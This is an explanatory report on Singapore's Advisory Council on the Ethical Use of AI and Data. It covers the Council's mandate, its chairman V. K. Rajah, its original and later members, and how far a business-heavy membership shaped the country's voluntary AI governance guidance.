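# The Members and Chairman of Singapore's Advisory Council on the Ethical Use of AI and Data

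## What was the Council for, and who led it?

Singapore's government set up the Advisory Council on the Ethical Use of AI and Data in 2018 to advise it on how companies should use artificial intelligence (AI) and data. The Minister for Communications and Information appointed its eleven members, most of whom came from business. The chairman was V. K. Rajah, a lawyer and former judge who had been Attorney-General until January 2017. The Council worked with the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency that regulates telecommunications and the media and promotes the digital economy. IMDA includes the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), Singapore's data protection regulator.

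IMDA therefore both protects consumers in the sectors it regulates and helps those sectors grow, two jobs that can conflict. It gave the Council both aims. IMDA's fact sheet accompanying the announcement, *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics Initiatives* (2018), refers to consumer confidence and to making Singapore "a leading hub for AI".

### The three initiatives of June 2018

The minister, S. Iswaran, announced the Council on 5 June 2018 at Innovfest Unbound, a technology conference in Singapore. Iswaran (2018), in *Speech by Mr S Iswaran, Minister for Communications and Information*, said that new technologies bring ethical problems along with economic benefits, and that "good regulation is needed to enable innovation by building public trust". He presented the Council together with two other projects meant to provide input to it.

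One was a discussion paper in which the PDPC proposed that decisions made by AI or with its help should be explainable, transparent and fair, and that AI systems should be human-centric. To put these two principles into practice, the PDPC sketched a four-stage framework in which a company would identify the objectives of its AI governance, choose suitable internal measures, set up ways of dealing with consumers, and build a method for making decisions and assessing risk. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, collaborated on the paper and planned to use it in talks with the financial industry. IMDA gave the paper to the Council to frame its deliberations, so the Council started from a text that regulators had written, in consultation with industry, before most members were appointed.

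The other project was a five-year research programme on the governance of AI and data use at Singapore Management University. IMDA and the National Research Foundation had jointly called for proposals, and the university won the award. Its researchers were to study the legal, ethical and policy questions, hold conferences, publish papers and support the Council's work.

Yeong Zee Kin, then IMDA's assistant chief executive for data innovation and protection, argued that legislation would be premature and could stifle innovation, because AI was still developing and businesses had only begun to explore it. He made this argument in *How Singapore aims to ensure consumer trust in Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with ITU News, the news service of the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. He also thought it a mistake to wait until problems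 had occurred, so he saw the Council as a middle course. It would hold discussions and produce voluntary guidance, and the results would help the government judge whether it needed to regulate later.

Yeong argued for ethics largely on commercial grounds, saying that responsible use of AI would earn consumers' trust and so make them more willing to use AI products. In a footnote to its fact sheet, IMDA defined ethics fairly narrowly, as covering fairness, transparency and the ability to explain an AI's decision. AI's effect on jobs does not obviously fit that definition, but the Council took up the subject within about a year.

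### Tasks and legal standing

IMDA wanted the Council to help it reach three groups. The Council would talk to companies' ethics boards about the ethical issues that arise when private firms use AI and data, and to consumer advocates about what consumers expected and would accept. It would also press private investors to consider ethics before investing in businesses that develop or adopt AI. Working through investors offered a way to influence young companies, many of which would have had no ethics board.

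According to the fact sheet, the Council would also help IMDA establish a panel of legal and technical experts and a second panel of international experts. Iswaran did not mention this in his speech. When IMDA (2018) published the full membership on 30 August, it used looser wording, saying that the Council would have a secretariat and could draw on technical, legal, ethics and international experts, as well as representatives of consumers and civil society. IMDA did not name any of these experts in the release or explain who would staff the secretariat.

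The Council's stated role was to help the government develop ethics standards and reference frameworks, and to publish voluntary guidelines, how-to guides and codes of practice for companies. Yeong said one of its first tasks was to expand the framework in the PDPC's discussion paper into a model that businesses could adopt. That work led to the Model AI Governance Framework (the Model Framework), Singapore's voluntary guidance for companies that use AI.

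The Council had no power to make or enforce rules, so a company could ignore its guidance without breaking any. When Iswaran and IMDA announced the Council, they cited no statute that created it and gave it no authority to demand information from companies, investigate complaints or impose penalties. Singapore did have a binding law on personal data, the Personal Data Protection Act. Iswaran described a review of that act in the speech announcing the Council, but he gave the Council no part in the review.

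Any stronger effect would have to come through other bodies. Yeong acknowledged that the government could use the Council's recommendations as grounds for regulation. Industry regulators could also adapt the voluntary framework to their sectors, and he gave the Monetary Authority of Singapore as an example.

Neither Iswaran nor IMDA asked the Council to examine how the government itself used AI. Yeong described the Council's subject as the use of data-driven technologies "in the private sector", and IMDA's list of tasks covers companies, their customers and their investors. Iswaran did hope that the discussion paper would give public and private organisations a common language.

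### V. K. Rajah's career

Rajah had spent about twenty years in commercial law and thirteen in public service before he became chairman. The most exact dates come from *Masters of the Bench*, a set of biographies from Middle Temple, the London legal society that made him an honorary member in 2014. He graduated in law from the National University of Singapore in 1982, joined the firm Rajah & Tann the following year, and was its managing partner from 1986 to 2003. In January 1997 he became a Senior Counsel (SC), a rank for leading advocates. Lee Hsien Loong, then prime minister, wrote in *Valedictory Letter from PM Lee Hsien Loong to Attorney-General V K Rajah* (2017) that Rajah was in the first group to receive the title and had led one of the country's largest law firms.

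He joined the bench as a Judicial Commissioner, a fixed-term judicial post, on 2 January 2004 and became a full judge on 1 November that year. On 11 April 2007 he became a Judge of Appeal, a member of Singapore's highest court. Shorter biographies combine the first two posts. IBA's *Speaker details*, for an International Bar Association event in August 2025, lists him only as a High Court judge from 2004 to 2007, which is consistent with these dates.

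Rajah left the bench on 25 June 2014 to become Attorney-General, the government's chief legal adviser and public prosecutor. His term ended on 14 January 2017 because he had reached the retirement age of 60, as the Prime Minister's Office explained in *Appointment of Attorney-General and Deputy Attorney-General (November 2016)* (2016). In a farewell letter reported by Malay Mail (2017), Lee credited him with emphasising fair outcomes even when cases went against the prosecution. Lee cited a 2015 appeal in which prosecutors took the unprecedented step of asking for a lower sentence on behalf of an accused person. He also recalled that in 2004 Rajah had headed a committee to promote wider use of Singapore law in the region, so Rajah had already led a group with a policy brief.

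After retiring from public service, he became an international arbitrator, a private judge whom the parties to a commercial dispute agree to accept, and he was working as one when he became chairman. IMDA's *Council Members of the Advisory Council on the Ethical use of AI*, the official list of members, gives his affiliation as Essex Court Chambers Duxton, a legal practice. He has since become a vice president of the International Chamber of Commerce's Court of Arbitration, as Law.asia's *ICC Court appoints three Asian VPs* reported, and he still held that post in January 2026.

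### Why Rajah?

Iswaran named Rajah as chairman in the speech of 5 June 2018 and announced the other ten members 86 days later, on 30 August. It is not known whether Rajah had a say in choosing them.

The government published no reason for choosing him. Iswaran said that Rajah had "kindly accepted our invitation" and that he looked forward to his leadership. IMDA's fact sheet covered the appointment in one sentence. In August the agency wrote that all eleven members had been "selected for their ability to contribute to the Advisory Council's objectives", a criterion too broad to explain why any particular member was chosen.

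What he brought to the post must therefore be inferred from his career. His main appeal was probably that he was senior and had no AI product to sell. Google, Microsoft and Alibaba all had people on the Council, and a chairman from any of them would have raised the suspicion that the industry was writing its own guidance. As a retired judge, he was a safer choice. Judges spend their careers hearing opposing parties and giving reasons for their decisions, which is close to what the PDPC wanted from companies when it asked for AI decisions to be explainable and fair. His two decades in commercial practice would also have taught him how businesses respond to advice they are free to ignore.

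Rajah was an outsider to the technology industry but hardly to the state, which he had served as chief legal adviser for two and a half years. His published biographies mention no technical training and no earlier work on AI. On technical questions, he presumably relied on the other members, IMDA's staff and any experts the secretariat could call on.

### Rajah's public acts as chairman

There is little public record of his work in the role. He appeared in the group photograph from the Council's first meeting on 30 November 2018, but IMDA's *Inaugural Meeting of Singapore's Advisory Council on the Ethical Use of AI* (2018) instead quoted Janil Puthucheary, a Senior Minister of State.

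Rajah's fullest statement as chairman was his signed foreword to PDPC's *A Guide to Job Redesign in the Age of AI* (2020). He wrote that people were understandably anxious about AI because it could automate routine tasks and, more significantly, replace human thinking in decisions. He said the COVID-19 pandemic had made this worse by squeezing years of technological change into months. To address this anxiety, he wrote, businesses needed to earn their customers' trust. He called building trust with employees "an uncompromising priority", which meant understanding their worries about AI and helping their work evolve. He also said the guide "does not pretend to have a monopoly on wisdom".

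The guide is also the best example of how the Council's mandate worked in practice. In 2019 the Council invited the Lee Kuan Yew Centre for Innovative Cities, a research centre at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, to suggest ways of making it easier to adopt digital technologies at work. The centre's chair, Chan Heng Chee, was also a member of the Council and signed the preface in both capacities. Her researchers proposed that employers look at the separate tasks within a job instead of asking whether AI will replace the job. An employer lists the tasks, estimates how AI could affect each one, and decides whether AI should do it. The employer then asks managers and staff which tasks they value, sets a timetable, and combines the remaining tasks into a new job. One example divides an information security analyst's job into eleven tasks, including training users and encrypting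 transmissions.

IMDA and the PDPC launched the guide on 4 December 2020. SUTD's launch notice, *A Guide to Job Redesign in the Age of AI* (2020), describes this as done "under the guidance of" the Council. The two agencies hold the copyright. The Council made the initial request, contributed a foreword and gave its support.

PDPC also asks little of employers in the guide. It states that the guide is not meant to be prescriptive, to suggest that companies should adopt AI without job losses, or to imply a moral obligation against retrenchment. The guide does not cover the ethics of hiring and firing. An employee who had read Rajah's foreword might have expected more. But a voluntary guide from a body without powers depends on employers choosing to use it, and firm commitments on redundancies would probably have put many of them off.

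Rajah's last known public act as chairman was to moderate a panel on the strategic value of AI governance at the ATxAI Conference on 14 July 2021. IMDA, the PDPC and the National University of Singapore organised the conference as part of a larger technology event, Asia Tech x Singapore. Josephine Teo, who had succeeded Iswaran as minister, opened it by committing S$50 million over five years to digital trust. *The building blocks of trustworthy AI*, Ong's article on IMDA's website, reports that the panel's speakers thought ethics guidelines help companies deliver reliable products and stay in the market, and that time spent on building trust "is not a liability". They also wanted international talks to continue so that different guidelines could be aligned. Ong reported these as the panel's shared conclusions and attributed none of them to Rajah, so the article is evidence that Rajah was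 still chairman but tells us little about his own views.

His speaker profile from Asia Tech x Singapore, for the same day, also gives his title as chairman. No later dated source found so far does. A 2024 notice from the Indian law university NLU Delhi, *Mr. V. K. Rajah agrees to be the Chair*, covers his judicial career and arbitration work but omits the Council. His International Bar Association biographies also omit it, including the most recent, which appears in IBA's *Speaker details* for a January 2026 symposium. These omissions are weak evidence that he had stepped down, since all of these biographies were for audiences interested in arbitration and might have left out an advisory post anyway.

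There is no known announcement of his departure or a successor. Iswaran and IMDA both called him the "inaugural" chairman in 2018, which suggests they expected others to follow, but they set no term for him or the Council.

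## Who were the members, how were they chosen and who joined later?

Iswaran announced the full membership on 30 August 2018, at the first anniversary of AI Singapore, the national AI research programme. IMDA's *Annex A*, published the same day, lists each member's name, post and organisation. The table below gives those affiliations, and its last column adds a line on each person, including some well-known earlier posts that IMDA left out.

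| Member | Listed affiliation, August 2018 | Relevant background |
|---|---|---|
| V. K. Rajah SC (chairman) | Essex Court Chambers Duxton (Singapore Group Practice) | Former Attorney-General and judge, by then an arbitrator |
| Jenni Aldrich | Asia Pacific Vice President of Legal, Google | Senior company lawyer with a regional post |
| Amit Anand | Co-founder and Managing Partner, Jungle Ventures | Venture capitalist who backs young technology companies |
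| Chan Heng Chee | Singapore University of Technology and Design (chairman of its Lee Kuan Yew Centre for Innovative Cities) | Political scientist and former ambassador to the United States |
| Chen Wei | Chief Operating Officer, Social Credits | Company executive with the title of Dr |
| Chia Song Hwee | President and Chief Operating Officer, Temasek International | Former chief executive of the chipmaker Chartered Semiconductor |
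| Andreas Ebert | Worldwide National Technology Officer, Office of the CTO, Industries, Microsoft | Technology executive with a worldwide post |
| Piyush Gupta | Chief Executive Officer, DBS Group | Banker who had led DBS since 2009 |
| Hamidah Aidillah Mustafa | Founder, Parrot Social | Entrepreneur |
| Peter Ho | Chairman, National Supercomputing Centre Steering Committee | Former head of Singapore's civil service |
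| Sara Yu Siying | Vice President, Deputy General Counsel, Partner, Alibaba Group | Senior company lawyer |

### The balance of seats

Eight of the eleven members were listed with companies: three with global technology firms, two with investors, one with a bank and two with what appear to be small companies. Chan was the only academic and Ho the only member listed at a public body. The eleventh member was the chairman, Rajah. His legal practice is arguably a business too, but he was probably not there to represent it.

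This count understates the state's presence. Temasek International is the management arm of Temasek, an investment company owned by the Singapore government and the largest shareholder in DBS. Chia is counted here as an investor, though the state ultimately owned his employer. Chan had been an ambassador, Ho had run the civil service and Rajah had been Attorney-General. So at least four of the eleven had worked for the government or a company it owned, and officials would have known most of the Singaporean institutions on the list well.

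Google and Alibaba were each represented by a lawyer, and Microsoft by a technology executive. With Rajah, that made at least three lawyers on the Council. Google and Alibaba may have regarded AI ethics in 2018 mainly as a question of future regulation, which a legal department would normally handle. Besides her legal role, Yu had a say in running Alibaba because she was a partner, one of a small group of senior managers who have the right to nominate most of the board.

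None of the eleven listed posts mentions AI, data or ethics. The closest were Ebert's technology post and Ho's post with a national facility that provides high-performance computing. A job title is only a rough guide to what someone knows, and Gupta or Chia could have dealt with AI projects every week. Still, IMDA seems to have prioritised seniority over specialist knowledge, which it could do because it had promised the Council access to outside experts.

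Anand and Chia, the two investors, were useful in a more specific way, because they could make the Council's case for ethical investing to colleagues and competitors. Anand's firm, Jungle Ventures, invests in start-ups, while Chia's, Temasek, is large enough to take stakes in established companies around the world.

### How officials described the choice

Neither Iswaran nor IMDA said how they chose the members. There is no known call for applications, list of nominees or account of who drew up the names. The only published criterion, an "ability to contribute", rules out few candidates, so the best evidence of what officials wanted is how they described the types of member.

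Descriptions of the council's membership changed during 2018. In June, officials planned to combine "private sector thought leaders in AI and Big Data" with "representatives for consumer interest", according to PR Newswire's *Singapore Implements Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics Initiatives*. The private-sector members were to come from local and international companies. The news site GovInsider described three planned groups in *Singapore sets up AI ethics council*: users of AI, technology companies, and people who could provide social and consumer perspectives.

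When IMDA published the names in August, it mentioned only three groups: international leaders in AI, such as Google, Microsoft and Alibaba; leaders of local companies that were keen to use AI; and "advocates of social and consumer interests". Three months later, IMDA repeated this description in *Inaugural meeting of the Advisory Council* and added that members also came from academia and government.

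The additions suit Chan and Ho, neither of whom obviously matched the June plan. IMDA may have picked some members for their standing and then widened its description to include them. It could equally have wanted an academic and a former official from the start but not mentioned them in a short announcement.

The Council's business majority was deliberate. Yeong Zee Kin, the IMDA official who had argued against early legislation, described its composition as "industry-led" in *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Singapore*, slides published by the ASEAN Law Association, a regional lawyers' body. He said the Council included private-sector thought leaders and consumer advocates, and he wanted it to act as a "barometer of business needs and consumer sentiments" while the government planned its AI policy.

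The slides also help to explain why no serving regulator had a seat. Yeong showed a separate Regulators Roundtable on AI Governance, where sector regulators and public agencies would try to agree on common principles across sectors. In his diagram, the Council provides the views of industry and consumers, and the Roundtable provides those of regulators. Ho does not fit neatly into either group. He had retired from the civil service years earlier and chaired the steering committee of a computing centre, a public body with no regulatory role.

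IMDA published no rule on whether a seat belonged to the individual or to the employer. It named individuals in its list, but in its press releases it described the members as leaders in AI "such as Google, Microsoft and Alibaba", as if the companies themselves had joined. It is therefore unclear whether Aldrich could have kept her seat when she changed jobs or Google could have replaced her with a colleague.

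### Who spoke for consumers and society?

Officials consistently promised members who would speak for consumers but never identified them. None of the eleven members had a listed affiliation with a consumer association, a trade union or a charity. Yeong used "representatives" and "advocates" for the same group, although the words imply different things. A representative normally answers to the people represented, and the listed affiliations do not show that any member answered to a body of consumers.

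Who filled the role can only be inferred by elimination. Aldrich, Ebert and Yu clearly belong with the technology providers. Gupta is the easiest to place among the local business leaders, and Chia and Anand probably belong there too. Apart from the chairman, that leaves Chan, Chen, Hamidah and Ho for the role.

Ho most naturally fits IMDA's later reference to government, and Chan its reference to academia. Chan could also have counted as representing society, since her research centre studied how people live and work in cities and later wrote the Council's guide to redesigning jobs. Hamidah and Chen are then the most likely consumer advocates, mainly because they don't obviously fit elsewhere among IMDA's three groups.

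However, Hamidah and Chen may have been there as entrepreneurs who used AI or hoped to, without being expected to speak for consumers. At the first meeting, Janil Puthucheary thanked "companies large and small" for attending, and Parrot Social and Social Credits are the most likely small ones. IMDA named their companies but didn't say what they sold or to whom, and "Social" in a company's name could refer to social media as easily as to a social purpose.

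Or IMDA may not have divided the members so strictly. Any of them could have raised consumers' concerns, and Gupta's bank depended on millions of retail customers. But a chief executive who knows what customers want still has a duty to the bank when its interests conflict with theirs. If IMDA relied on members like him for the consumer's view, it had a looser idea of representation than its June announcement implied.

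### Kathy Baxter and Shameek Kundu

The members from all three technology companies attended the Council's first meeting. ACN Newswire published a group photograph whose caption lists Aldrich, Ebert and Yu, along with Chen and Hamidah. There is no known official list of members after 2018, and the evidence on later membership comes almost entirely from members' own biographies and interviews. Two people who were not on the original list had joined by July 2022.

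One member was Kathy Baxter, who worked on responsible AI at Salesforce, an American business software company. The earliest dated evidence of her membership is *Kathy Baxter, Principal Architect of Ethical AI Practice for Salesforce* (2022), which announced on 26 July 2022 that she was joining the board of EqualAI, an American nonprofit that works to reduce unconscious bias in AI. The announcement included Singapore's Council among the ethics advisory councils on which she served. She had evidently joined the Council before that day, but the date is unknown.

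Baxter had studied engineering psychology at the Georgia Institute of Technology and worked in user experience research at Google, eBay and Oracle. Her background differed from that of the senior lawyers and chief executives on the council in 2018. At Salesforce she drew on research to develop good practice in responsible AI, aiming to educate the company's staff, its customers and the wider industry.

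Baxter described some of her work outside the company in a July 2024 interview, Tech Brew's *Salesforce’s principal AI ethicist on the state of AI regulation worldwide*. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, had released a draft of its guidance on managing AI risks. Baxter thought the draft was unusable and told the agency that if a motivated expert could not use it, less motivated people had no chance. NIST then took her on as an unpaid visiting fellow, the first from outside academia to join the work, and had to create a new job code for her. She considered the published version much more usable.

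In the same interview she said of Singapore, "I'm on their Ethical Use of AI and Data Advisory Council". This is the best evidence of her membership, since it comes directly from her and uses almost the official name. She did not describe the Council's work, but she described Singapore's approach as hands-off on regulation and generous with resources to help companies build AI responsibly. She also wanted countries to identify the requirements they shared, which she put at about 80%, and then specify what differed in each country.

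The other later member was Shameek Kundu, a specialist in data and AI in finance. He was Group Chief Data Officer at Standard Chartered, an international bank, until 2020, then joined TruEra, an American start-up that sold tools for testing and monitoring AI. In July 2022, he briefed journalists for the National Press Foundation, an American organisation that trains reporters. According to the foundation's biography of him, he was a member of the Singapore government's "Advisory Council on Data and AI Ethics".

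That is not quite the Council's name, and his other biographies give further variations. An undated one from Kisaco Research, an events company, uses "Advisory Council on AI and Data". These names almost certainly refer to the Council, because Singapore is not known to have had another government council on the ethics of AI and data. But they are inexact, so the evidence for Kundu is slightly weaker than for Baxter.

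Kundu had already helped write the Monetary Authority of Singapore's principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency in finance, according to SCAI's *Shameek Kundu* (2025), a biography on the website of the Singapore Conference on AI, a government event. He had also been a member of a Bank of England forum on AI. He would have been a strong candidate if officials wanted someone who had applied such principles inside a large bank.

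Both newcomers had jobs that dealt directly with responsible AI, which was not mentioned in any of the 2018 posts. Neither was a consumer representative. Baxter worked for a company that sells AI products, and Kundu worked for one that stood to gain if more businesses had their AI tested. It is unknown whether they replaced earlier members or enlarged the Council, or whether other people joined in the same period without mentioning it in a biography.

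Kundu later became executive director of the AI Verify Foundation, an IMDA subsidiary that develops open-source tools for testing AI systems. In its April 2025 biography of him, SCAI still says that he "serves" on the Council. If he was a member throughout, he kept his seat when he changed employers, which suggests that the seat belonged to him rather than to his employer. His continued membership would also mean that the head of an IMDA subsidiary was advising IMDA, which is rather different from the outside advice that officials described in 2018.

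### Did Baxter move to another council?

Until late 2024, Baxter's biographies listed two separate roles in Singapore, one on the Council and one with the AI Verify Foundation. Both roles appear in CES's *Kathy Baxter*, written for a technology trade show in January 2024; Salesforce's *Kathy Baxter, Principal Architect, Responsible AI & Tech*, last updated on 1 November 2024; and Stanford Law School's undated *Kathy Baxter*.

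The World Economic Forum's biography, *Kathy Baxter*, lists only one Singapore role, as a member of "Singapore's AI Verify Foundation Advisory Council", and does not mention the ethical use of AI and data. It is probably newer than the Salesforce biography, because Salesforce lists a World Economic Forum council on data equity among her past roles, while the Forum lists her as a current member of a council on "data frontiers", which sounds like its successor.

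The simplest explanation is that her membership had not changed and someone made an editing mistake. The older biographies name the Council and then the Foundation in a single phrase, joined only by "and", so someone shortening it could easily have attached "Advisory Council" to the wrong organisation.

The new wording could also be accurate. The Foundation may have set up an advisory council or taken over the original one. A second version of the biography from the World Economic Forum calls Baxter a senior adviser to EqualAI instead of a board member but keeps the same words about Singapore. This is slight evidence that the wording wasn't a mistake, although people often copy old errors when they update a biography.

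The Foundation's known structure leaves the matter unresolved. Under the AI Verify Foundation membership charter, each Premier Member, the top class of member, has one representative on the Governing Committee, and those representatives elect the chair. Salesforce was a Premier Member from the start, so Baxter could have been its representative, but a governing committee has a different job from an advisory council. There is no known announcement that the Foundation absorbed the Council.

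The two bodies share several organisations, so an editor in another country could reasonably have assumed that the Council was part of the Foundation. The AI Verify Foundation launched with seven Premier Members: IMDA, Microsoft, Google, Salesforce, IBM, Red Hat and Aicadium, an AI company that belonged to Temasek. Four of the six besides IMDA had a link to someone who had sat on the Council, through Ebert, Aldrich, Baxter and Chia.

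### Terms, departures and present status

Members had no fixed terms, so they could have left, or the Council could have stopped meeting, without a set date for the government to announce it. No reappointments or departures are on record. Gupta retired from DBS in March 2025, so his listed affiliation is out of date, but it is unclear whether or when he left the Council.

The SCAI biography of 26 April 2025 is the latest dated sign that the Council existed. It appears on a government website, which gives it some weight, but conference organisers usually print what speakers send them, and speakers reuse old text. An undated OECD biography, *Shameek Kundu*, uses "has served" for his role on Singapore's "Data and AI Ethics Advisory Board". This could mean he had left, because the same sentence covers his work for the Bank of England, which the National Press Foundation had already put in the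 past tense by 2022, but "has served" can also describe a current post.

Kundu's biographies are unreliable on such details. Kisaco Research lists him as a current member of the Bank of England forum, while the National Press Foundation lists him as a former one. Baxter's July 2024 interview is firmer evidence and makes it very likely that the Council still existed then, at least formally. It is harder to establish whether the Council was active, because neither Baxter nor the organisations that published these biographies mentioned a recent meeting or recent advice.

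There is no known notice of the Council's closure and no known official list of its current members, so its status in 2026 is unknown.

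## How far did the mix of members shape the advice?

### The first meeting

The Council first met on 30 November 2018, three months after Iswaran announced its members. The caption to the group photograph lists all eleven members, along with Janil Puthucheary. No account of any later meeting has been found.

IMDA gave the discussion one paragraph in its press release. Members discussed the PDPC's discussion paper, which had by then become a "draft model framework", and made "many suggestions" for improving it. IMDA did not say what the suggestions were or who made them. The only specific request it reported was that the draft go out for wider consultation.

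The release quotes only Janil, who thanked a "strong and diverse transnational mix of members" for attending and said that a trusted AI ecosystem was critical to the digital economy. Without remarks from Rajah or any other member, it is impossible to tell whether the chairman steered the discussion, or whether Google's lawyer and the founder of Parrot Social wanted different things.

### From discussion paper to Model Framework

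Singapore released the first edition of the Model Framework at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 23 January 2019, 54 days after that meeting, so officials had probably done much of the drafting before the Council met. In *Keynote Speech by Mr Tan Kiat How, Commissioner of PDPC*, Tan (2018) told a privacy conference in July 2018 that the PDPC would work with the Council to turn the paper into a model framework "in the coming months".

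PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2019) is close to the earlier text. It keeps both guiding principles unchanged, along with the method for deciding how much to leave to a machine. A company can let AI suggest options while a person decides, let a person set the goal while AI suggests how to reach it, or let AI decide alone within limits set in advance. The more likely and severe the harm to a customer, the stronger the case for leaving the decision to a person.

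Most of the visible changes are in how the material is arranged. The PDPC moved the objectives into the introduction and gave operations management its own chapter, which covers data and the choice of AI models. It also added a glossary of ethical principles and a case study of UCARE.AI, a start-up that predicts hospital bills.

The PDPC credited the Council with giving advice on the first edition, and Iswaran mentioned it in his foreword, but neither attributed any particular passage to it. The closest match with the Council's known views is the PDPC's decision to publish the edition for consultation, as members had asked. The PDPC might have done this anyway, since IMDA had called the June paper a "living document" from the start.

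The second edition, the PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), was published on 21 January 2020. It kept the line crediting the Council's advice, but Iswaran did not mention the Council in his new foreword. He credited the experience of organisations that had adopted AI, and feedback from Singapore's participation in expert groups run by the European Commission and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. The PDPC added examples from companies and advised firms to consider whether a harm could be reversed. It also issued a separate self-assessment guide, prepared with the World Economic Forum.

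The membership's influence is clearer in the 2020 guide to job redesign. In both editions of the Model Framework, the PDPC left AI's effect on employment to other forums. The Council asked Chan Heng Chee's research centre to take up the subject, and the guide's task-by-task method draws heavily on work the centre had done since 2014. With a different academic on the Council, the guide might have had different authors and a different method, or might not have been written at all.

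PDPC and its partners thanked 35 organisations and individuals for comments on that guide. Those thanked included Alibaba, DBS, Google and Microsoft, which all employed Council members, and the National Trades Union Congress (NTUC), Singapore's union federation. The unions had no seat on the Council, but NTUC's comments may have led to the guide's suggestion that employers work with unions on training and on minimising retrenchment. The guide does not give a source for that suggestion.

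### Did business members produce business-friendly advice?

One reason to think the mix of members shaped the advice is that most of them came from firms that sold, funded or used AI. Those members had little reason to ask for anything stricter than voluntary guidance.

Changes in the text lend this some support. The PDPC's *Discussion Paper on Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Personal Data* (2018) lists algorithm audits, in which an expert examines how an AI system reaches its decisions, among the practices that help make decisions traceable. The PDPC thought audits could foster consumers' trust if done well. By 2020 it was advising that audits be done only when necessary, and at a regulator's request as part of a forensic investigation. It also told readers to weigh the cost and protect trade secrets. Google and Microsoft, whose algorithms are valuable, had an obvious interest in that change.

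The PDPC also narrowed the range of companies it was addressing. In June 2018 it thought firms using off-the-shelf AI could learn from its description of how companies deploy AI, for instance about bias hidden in training data. The Model Framework excluded firms whose ordinary software had merely gained AI features in an update. This probably saved software suppliers some awkward questions from customers. But the limit was sensible whoever proposed it, because it meant a small firm did not need an AI policy every time its office software changed.

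Neither change can be traced to the Council. The PDPC had raised the commercial confidentiality of algorithms in the June paper, before the government named the members, and many companies outside the Council, including Facebook and Apple, commented on the later editions. One small edit went against a member's apparent interest. In 2019 the PDPC used a bank loan as its example of a decision with less impact on a person than a medical diagnosis. This suited banks, because a refused loan can matter a great deal to the applicant. In 2020 the PDPC replaced the loan with a product recommendation, although the head of DBS was, as far as is known, still a member.

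The dates are a bigger problem for the claim, because officials had settled the basic approach before Iswaran announced the members on 30 August 2018. On 5 June the PDPC argued for "light-touch" governance and warned against prescriptive rules "laid down prematurely", and IMDA gave the Council the job of helping to produce voluntary guidance. In July Tan warned that stringent data protection laws might stifle innovation, although he thought that too relaxed an approach would lose public trust. He also said the Council would produce model frameworks and voluntary industry codes.

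Even if the Council's members did not shape the guidance, businesses may have. PDPC thanked thirteen public bodies, six technology companies, two industry groups and a doctor who ran a medical business for their comments on the discussion paper. The companies included Microsoft, Facebook and Amazon Web Services. The list included the state's competition and consumer regulator but no consumer association. If businesses persuaded officials to keep the guidance voluntary, they probably did so before the Council had any members.

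More likely, government policy shaped both the Council's membership and its advice. Officials wanted companies to adopt AI, wanted consumers to trust it, and thought legislation premature. A government with those aims would want business leaders on its council, because they know what companies will accept, and would also prefer voluntary guidance. Business members and voluntary guidance would then appear together even if the members had no influence on the advice. Officials were open about the tilt towards business, and Yeong's phrase "industry-led" reappears in IMDA's *Background on Singapore's AI approach* (2019), written to accompany an international award.

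Later policy fits this explanation. Singapore's general AI guidance was still voluntary in 2026, and *Singapore's AI Ecosystem* (2026), a report by the Dutch government's enterprise agency, RVO, classes the country's approach as soft law. Denise Wong, who became the PDPC's commissioner in April 2026, said in DPEX Network's *PDPC Commissioner Denise Wong on Governing Agentic AI* (2026) that officials try not to be "too prescriptive" when they write guidance. The PDPC had used almost the same wording in 2018, and Wong used it five years after Rajah's last known public appearance as chairman.

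The members could still have influenced the advice through what they left out. Yeong said the Council's roles included recommending issues for legislation, but it is not known to have proposed any binding rules. A council that included a consumer association or a union might have done so, though it is unclear whether the government would have listened.

Minutes and drafts would settle much of this, especially the draft that members saw in November 2018, their comments on it, and the next version. If officials removed a strict provision after members objected, that would be good evidence of influence. If the November draft matched the January text, the Council probably contributed little beyond its endorsement. Researchers would also need the comments that members' employers sent separately. PDPC thanked nineteen organisations for feedback on the first edition, including DBS, Microsoft Asia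 and Temasek International, so a suggestion from DBS could have come from Piyush Gupta at a Council meeting or from the bank's compliance staff. None of these documents is known to be public.

### Arguments for and against the mix

The best argument for a council of this kind is that people who run banks and technology companies know where AI is in use and which safeguards would be workable. The guidance was also voluntary, so it mattered more than usual that companies liked it, because a strict code that nobody adopted would have protected no one. The Council heard from large suppliers and also from companies such as DBS, which used AI without selling it and had problems of their own.

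In *Singapore's model framework to balance innovation and trust in AI*, published on the OECD's AI policy website, officials similarly argued that no one sector had all the answers and that consultation would make the guidance practical enough for companies to adopt. Iswaran wrote in 2020 that a diverse range of organisations had adopted the framework's practices, but he gave no figure.

Support from outside the government is more general. *Governing intelligence*, an academic study of Singapore's AI policy, describes the approach as collaborative and consensual, and suggests it may appeal to other countries, provided they allow for differences in their societies and institutions. An earlier commentary, SUTD's *Keep an eye on AI and Big Data* (2018), called the plan for a council "arguably far-sighted". It appeared eight weeks before the government announced the members, who included an SUTD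 professor, so it can't count as support for the people chosen.

The mix of members can be criticised for conflicts of interest and for who was missing. Members employed by AI suppliers were advising on standards for their employers' products, and no known rule required them to declare an interest or withdraw from a discussion. People whom AI might harm, such as a rejected loan applicant or a worker whose job had changed, had no organisation of their own on the council.

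The fullest criticism of this kind from Singapore is the Non-Profit Working Group on AI's *Response to the PDPC's "A Proposed Model AI Governance Framework"* (2019). The group included members of two volunteer organisations, DataKind SG and Effective Altruism SG, as well as AI researchers, data scientists and academics. They studied the framework's first edition for three months and noticed that the PDPC had thanked only corporations and trade organisations. They argued that other parties needed to represent society's interests, so the PDPC should actively seek out academics and civil society. They also suggested citizen juries, in which members of the public hear evidence about an issue and give their views.

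The group objected to the list of organisations consulted rather than the Council's membership, but its reasoning applies to both. It also pointed out that safeguards take time and money, so companies have less reason to follow a voluntary framework if they expect their rivals to ignore it. The group wanted the principles to be concrete enough for the PDPC to monitor compliance, for example by collecting samples of companies' data and decisions.

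The PDPC thanked the group by name in the second edition, as one of 38 organisations, but kept the framework voluntary. The group had been responding to the public consultation, so the Council's one recorded request may have helped bring in critics who were not represented among its own members.

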